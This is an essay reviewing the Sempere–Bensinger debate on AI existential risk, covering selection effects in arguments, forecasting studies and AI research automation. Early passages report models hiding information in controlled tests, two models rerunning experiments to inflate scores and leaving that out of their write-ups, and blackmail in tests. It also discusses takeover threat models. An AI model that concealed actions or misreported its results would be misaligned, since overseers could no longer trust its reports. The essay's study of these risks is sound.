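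Whether AI systems desire power may matter less than it seems, because Bensinger's argument doesn't depend on it. He imagines drawing a plan at random from all the plans that would achieve some superhumanly hard goal, such as fast computer emulations of human brains. He argues that instrumental convergence applies to the plans themselves and that most of them include gathering resources and removing threats, so the danger comes from the task and not from the agent's character. Nobody can test this on present systems, because none is known to have finished a task that hard.

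Later evidence has weakened the essay's case for doubting strategic deception. OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research reported in 2025 that leading models sometimes hid relevant information or actions in controlled tests. Training sharply reduced this behaviour, but the models also showed more awareness that they were being tested, which makes the improvement hard to interpret. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a case from ordinary research work, in an experiment by the research group Epoch AI. Two models that were struggling to improve a training method reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced better scores. Their transcripts show that they recognised this would inflate the results. One write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and the other left them out.

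Owen and Bye can't tell whether this behaviour was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherence. In any case, it falls well short of a treacherous turn, which requires patience and a plan. The researchers caught it by reading the transcripts, but this kind of evidence can't rule out competent deception, because such checks catch the clumsy cases first.

Later events have weakened the doubt about self-improvement the most. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic's model, Claude, writes more than 80% of the code the company adds to its codebase. In September OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Kahn reports that, by the company's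 own count, its agents do three days' work for every day its human researchers work.

These figures overstate how much faster AI itself improves, as OpenAI acknowledges. People there still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. The parts of a job that don't speed up limit how much faster the whole job gets. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and agents make it eight times as fast, the work as a whole goes only about 1.8 times as fast (1 / (0.5 + 0.5/8)).

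Epoch AI tested the harder part, having a new idea and making it work. It gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each and asked for a training technique to rival one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for its slower training, apparently by copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Newer models that seemed to have memorised the human paper still fell short of its score, so carrying out an idea was a bottleneck as well as finding one.

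Two case studies in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, on the site AI as Normal Technology, had a similar result. Agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to work on the central question of an unpublished paper. They did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected the agents' work.

The machine Sempere doubted, a program that rewrites itself without people, doesn't exist yet. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* agrees, and adds that such a program is not inevitable but could come sooner than most institutions are ready for. For now, a company uses each model to help build the next. This loop is slower than the one in the early arguments, but it is self-improvement of a kind, and Owen and Bye describe progress on their task as exceptionally fast. Sempere's reader on The Motte suggested a reason the loop might slow down.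 A misaligned network that trains a stronger one has the same alignment problem its makers had, and might hesitate to create a successor that doesn't share its goals.

### Danger in the limit

Sempere has a separate complaint about arguments that start from unlimited intelligence. He sets out the reasoning roughly as follows:

1. An arbitrarily intelligent or powerful process would be a great danger to humanity. So there is some level of intelligence, perhaps a very high one, at which such a process becomes dangerous.
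2. If AI keeps improving, it will eventually match a human mind and then greatly exceed it.
3. This would be dangerous.

Sempere agrees that this argument holds in the limit, but doubts that it justifies claims about specific dangers in the near future. The first step shows that a threshold exists but not where it is, and the second shows that AI will pass the human level but not by how much. The conclusion follows only if AI will reach the threshold, and a forecast for 2070 also requires AI to reach it by then. So even an accurate prediction of when AI will surpass people isn't enough to predict when it will become dangerous. Sempere expects the dangers of superintelligence to appear earlier in limited and less harmful forms.

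A commenter on the EA Forum connected this with a remark by the AI researcher Katja Grace, who suspected that the field had a habit by which "any force that isn't zero is taken to be arbitrarily intense", though she added that this might be very unfair. In the commenter's experience, takeover stories seldom cover how an AI would get laboratories and materials, or how people might fight back and cut the power.

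Bensinger argued that AGI poses a near-term danger because people rarely get very new software right on the first try, and with AGI they will eventually have to, even if they first get a few years to practise on weaker versions. Another commenter objected that this assumes a big jump just before AGI, because software that changes gradually gives people many tries. Bensinger accepted that he expects jumps, "click" moments when many abilities fall into place together. He also said he would be quite surprised if all the core ideas behind the first AGI were more than six years old.

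So far the record fits Sempere's expectation better. The blackmail and the inflated research results appeared in tests, where they did no serious harm, years before any system could threaten humanity. Abilities have also arrived unevenly. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen, 2026), OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help, but fail 75% of complex coding tasks related to running OpenAI's models. Abilities could still come together suddenly later, and early warnings help only if people act on them.

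### "AGI, so what?"

Sempere thinks that even a system that meets some workable definition of AGI might not change the world very much. It could look like magic to earlier generations, and people could still adapt to it as they did to electricity, the internet and social media. He grants that AGI could be as transformative as the industrial revolution, but says this doesn't commit him to believing that it would be maximally transformative.

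Bensinger accepted the logic but rejected the comparison with a steam engine. He wrote that science and reasoning are different because each discovery can lead to many others, and an AI that had mastered all the sciences could combine them. He would be very surprised by an AI that could do everything a physicist or a heart surgeon does but couldn't do other sciences or outperform people. He again used the game of Go as his model, though in medicine, unlike in Go, one has to wait for patients to get better or worse.

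Others have since defended Sempere's position more fully. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that even transformative technologies such as electricity are "normal" in their sense. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan called advanced AI transformative and expected its abilities to keep improving quickly, but argued that the pace of its effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change. AI may well speed up drug discovery, for example, while clinical trials still take years. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks.

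They present this as their worldview and as a programme of research, so it adds more argument than evidence, and the question remains unsettled. The bottlenecks they describe also apply mainly to people and organisations that follow the rules. A drug company has to wait for its trials, but an AI system trying to take power would have no reason to wait for a regulator. Sempere's reader on The Motte also saw a danger in ordinary adoption. Shareholders could save a lot of money by letting an AGI manage a company from the chief executive down, which would give it control over the staff before anyone knew whether it was safe.

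## Which arguments get made, and the pressure to accept them

Besides his doubts about vague concepts in the arguments he has heard, Sempere worries about arguments nobody has worked out, because no community has put as much effort into the case against danger as one small community has put into the case for it. Someone who reads everything on the subject could therefore find the case for danger stronger than it is. A commenter who summarised the essay gave an example in which a sceptic presents 20 units of evidence and the community answers with 50, but all the sceptics together might have 100, which nobody has added up.

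The essay quotes a discussion among unnamed members of Samotsvety. One member wrote that Christian apologists, libertarians and Marxists all tend to feel that they win the argument, because they have answers to the common objections while their own objections are new to their opponents. Far more people work full time defending Christianity than attacking it, so the balance of arguments seems to favour it even to a fair-minded reader. Similarly, someone whose first reaction to AI risk is that the chance must be one in a million will probably work on something else rather than spend years as the field's dissident. Even the researchers the field counts as sceptics, such as Ben Garfinkel and Rohin Shah, think AI is a very big deal.

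Sempere admits that true theories can show the same pattern. Defenders of evolution built up a similar stock of answers to creationists. A new scientific theory that contradicts accepted opinion would also attract mostly sympathisers at first, whether or not it later succeeded.

### Trammell's filter

Sempere links to a blog post by the economist Philip Trammell, who explained how a group can come to feel this secure even if its members judge every argument fairly. *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* (Noosphere89, 2025) quotes the central passage. In it, people hear a first round of arguments for an unusual claim. How compelling each person finds the arguments depends on their true strength plus random error. Those who find them weak leave, and the others stay for the next round.

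Suppose 1,000 people start, there are five rounds, and 70% of those who hear each round accept it.

| Round | Hear it | Accept it | Leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 700 | 300 |
| 2 | 700 | 490 | 210 |
| 3 | 490 | 343 | 147 |
| 4 | 343 | 240 | 103 |
| 5 | 240 | 168 | 72 |

Of the 240 people who hear every argument, 168 (70%) end as believers, but those 168 are only 17% of the original thousand. If all thousand had stayed for every round and accepted each argument at the same rate, most would still have rejected the claim at some point.

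The 832 sceptics are also scattered across five objections. The 240 people who reached the last round, who are the best informed, had all accepted the first four arguments, so they all reject the objections that 760 of the sceptics hold. A believer can truthfully tell almost any sceptic that the people who know the subject best think her objection is wrong. Sempere had heard enthusiasts make the similar claim that each newcomer has a unique reason for rejecting the theory and has to be won over individually.

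Agreement among people who have heard all the arguments is therefore weak evidence, because much of the information is in how many people dropped out earlier, and they usually aren't counted. Suppose that 80% of people accept each round if the claim is true and 60% if it is false. Someone who starts out undecided, and learns that a random person from the last round believes the claim, should move from 50% to only 57%. Learning that a random member of the original thousand ended up believing it would move them to 81%, because 33% of that group would end up believing the claim if it were true and only 8% if it were false.

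The filter works the same way on true claims, so it removes a reason for confidence in this claim but is not evidence that the claim is false.

### How much the imbalance matters

Bensinger didn't find the selection argument very strong. He thought that effective altruists look for flaws in their own arguments more than apologists do, and that the debate is old. Even if people put ten times as much effort into finding reasons to worry as reasons to relax, he argued, that matters much less for the thousandth argument than for the tenth. He thought a reader could spend a few more minutes looking for arguments and then judge them directly.

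That works if the missing arguments are short. But Bensinger also said that sceptics' efforts had been shallower, the kind people make to win a dispute at the water cooler or write a popular article. The Samotsvety discussion contains much the same point, that sceptics who leave early probably have objections the other side can rebut, but might have a competitive case if someone could force them to work on it for years. A search engine wouldn't find that case, because nobody has written it.

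Raemon, a LessWrong user who replied to Noosphere89, treats the critics' poor answers as evidence for AI risk. Raemon had been reluctant to fully accept the arguments for fear of being taken in by clever arguers. Over four years Raemon became more convinced, partly by reading critics such as the economist Robin Hanson, who seemed to miss the main points. Noosphere89 agreed that bad answers are some evidence, but thought selection so strong that arguments can provide only limited evidence. Under Trammell's filter, people who left early would also give bad answers, even if the claim were false. Raemon's later experience is stronger evidence, because some critics now engage with most of the real points and Raemon still finds that their objections, taken together, don't show that AI is safe.

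Bensinger also argued that incentives push the other way. Machine learning researchers greatly outnumber people who work on existential risk, the public defers to them, and they have financial and social reasons to say that their field isn't dangerous. He thought the comfortable position in effective altruism by 2023 was a medium-sized probability, high enough to match the worries of major funders but lower than MIRI's. The reader on The Motte with the 30% estimate replied to Sempere that people who expect superhuman AI to destroy the world seldom choose to build it, and that those already building it would have to give up their jobs if they changed their minds. But another reader there thought that alarm brings status, since a more dramatic warning draws a bigger crowd.

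These incentives are a good reason not to treat engineers' lack of concern as an independent judgment, which one EA Forum commenter wanted to do with Google's staff. But they don't fill the gap Sempere describes, because a researcher who thinks the risk is small and keeps quiet hasn't contributed an argument. Bensinger himself says the wish to seem respectable leads many researchers to avoid the subject. Another commenter objected that academics do reward papers showing the limits of AI systems, and that hours of work matter more than whether a community exists. Those papers mostly show what current systems can't do, which is a different matter from whether later systems will be safe.

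Sempere pointed out that Bensinger worked in research communications at MIRI, while nobody draws a salary from a "Machine Intelligence Skepticism Institute". Bensinger replied with a list he had written in 2018 of reasons to worry less, and with MIRI's history. MIRI began among technology enthusiasts with the aim of reaching AGI as fast as possible, and Yudkowsky concluded only in its first few years that AGI was dangerous. Its first big donor, Peter Thiel, supported it because he thought its members were optimistic about technology, and stopped within a few years when he concluded that they were too gloomy about humanity's prospects.

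This history counts against the idea that money produced MIRI's views, but it is less relevant to Trammell's filter, which acts on the people who later read, joined or funded MIRI. Sempere objects to the collective result, which can be lopsided even if every member is honest.

Bensinger warned Sempere against reasoning that lets a sceptic fault people whichever arguments they give. If they give more arguments for doom than for hope, the sceptic can accuse them of filtering, and if they give equal numbers, the sceptic can say that they don't really believe their high estimates. Sempere partly avoids this problem by making an exception for experiments and proofs, so he should give the laboratory findings on deception since 2023 weight that he would not give another essay.

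### The case against, since 2023

The imbalance was still visible two years later. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found that the press covered critics widely but that hardly any scholarly publications developed a systematic case against existential risk from AI. They therefore reconstructed three popular arguments themselves. Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, so this careful statement of the sceptics' arguments came partly from the other side of the debate.

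One of the three is the distraction argument, which holds that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harms AI does today. It usually includes the claim that such talk increases hype and investment. Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence for this claim and thought it more likely that ChatGPT had caused both the investment and the worry. Even if the distraction argument were sound, it would show only that people should direct their attention differently, not how probable a catastrophe is.

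Sempere's claim that no community works on the other side is less true than it was in 2023, because Narayanan and Kapoor lead a research programme on AI as a normal technology. A single programme is still a long way from parity, though.

### When the two sides hear each other out

Trammell's filter implies that many of the people who normally leave would stay unpersuaded even if they heard every argument. The Forecasting Research Institute has run two projects that come close to testing this. In 2022 it gave 169 specialists and "superforecasters" (generalists with outstanding forecasting records) four months and incentives to share their best arguments about threats to humanity. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views.

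The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a smaller, more intensive project that followed in April and May 2023. Eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, spent eight weeks reading and debating with eleven specialists who were worried about AI risk. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31. The sceptics' median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's went from 25% to 20%. Many participants said that the project's arguments weren't the reason their estimates changed.

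Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. Differing expectations about the next few years don't explain it either. Learning the answer to one of the best questions the participants found that would resolve by 2030 would, on average, close about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap. Both groups gave roughly a 90% chance that AI would exceed people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. But the median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. Over a thousand years, their estimates of severe harm from AI were close, at 40% and 30%.

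The sceptics also gave little weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, as Sempere does, and said that demonstrations of dangerous abilities would move them more. (His 10% is still about 80 times their estimate.)

The filter would produce this result, but so would stubbornness. The institute chose people because they disagreed strongly, and staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, helped find the worried ones. Researchers in other fields also find it hard to change each other's minds. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had worked with their opponents, about 34% reported a change of belief on either side, 24% reported none and 41% gave a more complicated answer.

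By September 2025, 38 of the 172 questions from the 2022 tournament had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compared the forecasts with the outcomes. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had assigned the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists 24.6%. For an AI performing at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%. Both groups underestimated the pace of AI progress, superforecasters more so, which weakens the case for trusting their instincts about AI. But across all subjects the two groups were about equally accurate, and short-run accuracy was not significantly correlated with views on long-term risk.

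The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a survey from April and May 2026, found that both groups had raised their expectations of AI's impact over the previous nine months. In the institute's next survey, both thought a major harmful event driven by AI was more likely than not by 2050. Such an event could fall far short of extinction, and the panels were not the same people as the two camps of 2023, so the surveys don't show those camps converging. But the results are consistent with the sceptics' prediction that events would change their minds more than arguments would.

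### Unfamiliar, or unconvinced

Some researchers think sceptics don't know the arguments. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, about 10% of those he emailed. Of the respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the term. Those who knew it better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, with a correlation of −0.23. Among respondents familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems more capable than people), 15% thought people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others.

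Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. Trammell's filter would produce the same pattern with the causation reversed, because people who find the first argument weak don't stay to learn the vocabulary. The correlation of −0.23 is also small, accounting for only about 5% of the variation in answers. Field ran an experiment that could help separate these explanations. He randomly assigned experts to read one of four passages, three warning of danger and one an ordinary news story, and found no significant effect on their opinions. A passage that takes less than five minutes to read is a weak test, but the result doesn't support the idea that sceptics only need more exposure to the arguments.

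Audiences at public talks may be easier to persuade. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of people at a Harvard event in March 2026, where Soares presented the case for danger and Kestin put counterarguments to him. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after, the median estimate of extinction or permanent disempowerment, assuming that companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from about 50% to about 70%. Nine of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates and none lowered them, while two of the ten who called themselves experts lowered theirs and none raised them.

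Two people are too few to show that knowledge protects anyone from persuasion. The newcomers may have learned something true, or they may have had no counterarguments ready. The audience had also chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and its starting estimate was far from 5%, the median answer AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023.

### Moving to the Bay Area, and going to camp

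Sempere noticed that people who move to the San Francisco Bay Area often come to think AI risk is higher. He suspects that leaders there treat belief in early AGI and high risk as a mark of rationality, which gives newcomers a strong incentive to be persuaded and to find arguments for that view. He adds that isolating people from their normal surroundings makes them more likely to accept unusual beliefs, whether or not those beliefs are true.

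He gives no figures, and there are innocent explanations. People who move there to work on AI were probably becoming more worried anyway, and they meet colleagues who know more than their old friends did. Bensinger thought that social pressure distorted people's views more in the wider culture, where the idea of AI killing everyone sounds like science fiction. Having peers to discuss it with made him feel freer to weigh both sides, though he accepted that Sempere might have experienced the opposite. Sempere answered that a community can defend itself against ordinary social pressure and still have a blind spot about its own favourite subject.

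Sempere's harshest evidence concerns CFAR's workshops. The former cofounder who alleged a hidden effort to frighten participants about AI also alleged that CFAR treated them like children, decided what they needed to hear, and arranged its lectures to keep them from noticing and objecting. The cofounder also said that staff sometimes asked whether the workshops were worth running, but that asking didn't change CFAR's strategy. These are one person's claims in a Facebook thread, and Sempere doesn't include a response from CFAR.

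Bensinger had attended workshops in 2013 and 2018. He thought one was decent and the other excellent, and he considered neither dishonest. He had heard conflicting stories about CFAR and distrusted some former staff, but he called the alleged dynamic a realistic way for things to go wrong and wanted to hear from others who had been there. Both accounts can be true, since a participant wouldn't necessarily see what the staff intended.

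Sempere says that in his own experience at ESPR, the summer camp for teenagers, the dynamics were at times worse than those the cofounder described, particularly before 2019. After speaking to an instructor, he added a note that ESPR had separated from CFAR after 2019 and had been trying to fix these problems. He regards the lesson as personal and doesn't expect it to generalise.

He draws on these experiences for what he calls "updating on virtue", which means giving a speaker's arguments more or less weight based on how honest and careful the speaker is, and whether they seem to argue in good faith or from a desire to control. This is reasonable for claims a listener can't check, since someone who would call the risk high whatever the facts were provides no evidence by saying so. But the listener should then return to the estimate they would have had without that speaker. Going lower would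 treat a manipulator's claim as evidence for the opposite, and manipulators sometimes recruit for sound causes.

### Deferring at a discount

The 80,000 Hours staff member with an estimate near 5% already made this kind of allowance. They found the arguments of well-informed people with high estimates persuasive, which led them to a middling probability, and then lowered it because of worries like Sempere's. They called this deferring "at a discount".

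They also saw that it could reward exaggeration. Suppose listeners divide every estimate by ten. A group that believes the risk is 50% will persuade them of only 5%, but can get them to 9% by announcing 90%. Listeners who suspect this will divide by more, and honest high estimates will lose their value along with the inflated ones. Another commenter accepted that the incentive could exist but didn't see it having an effect. Bensinger thought MIRI was more likely to have understated its worry over the years than overstated it.

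The same commenter suspected that people who say 5% often mean "can't rule it out". They argued that the factors behind any forecast of AI risk are uncertain by many orders of magnitude, so reasonable answers should range from one in 20 to one in a million. The sceptics in the 2023 collaboration gave about 0.1%, so the cluster near 5% may partly reflect who talks about AI risk on the EA Forum.

If the suspicion is right, a single number is a poor way to express that kind of doubt. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, recommends separately assessing the strength of the evidence for and against an outcome. In the method it uses, "belief" is the share of the evidence that supports the outcome, and "plausibility" is the share that doesn't contradict it. If 1% of the evidence points to catastrophe, 60% points to safety and the rest points neither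 way, belief in catastrophe is 1% and its plausibility is 40%. Someone with that evidence might well give an estimate of 5%, and so might someone with a great deal of evidence that the true chance is 5%.
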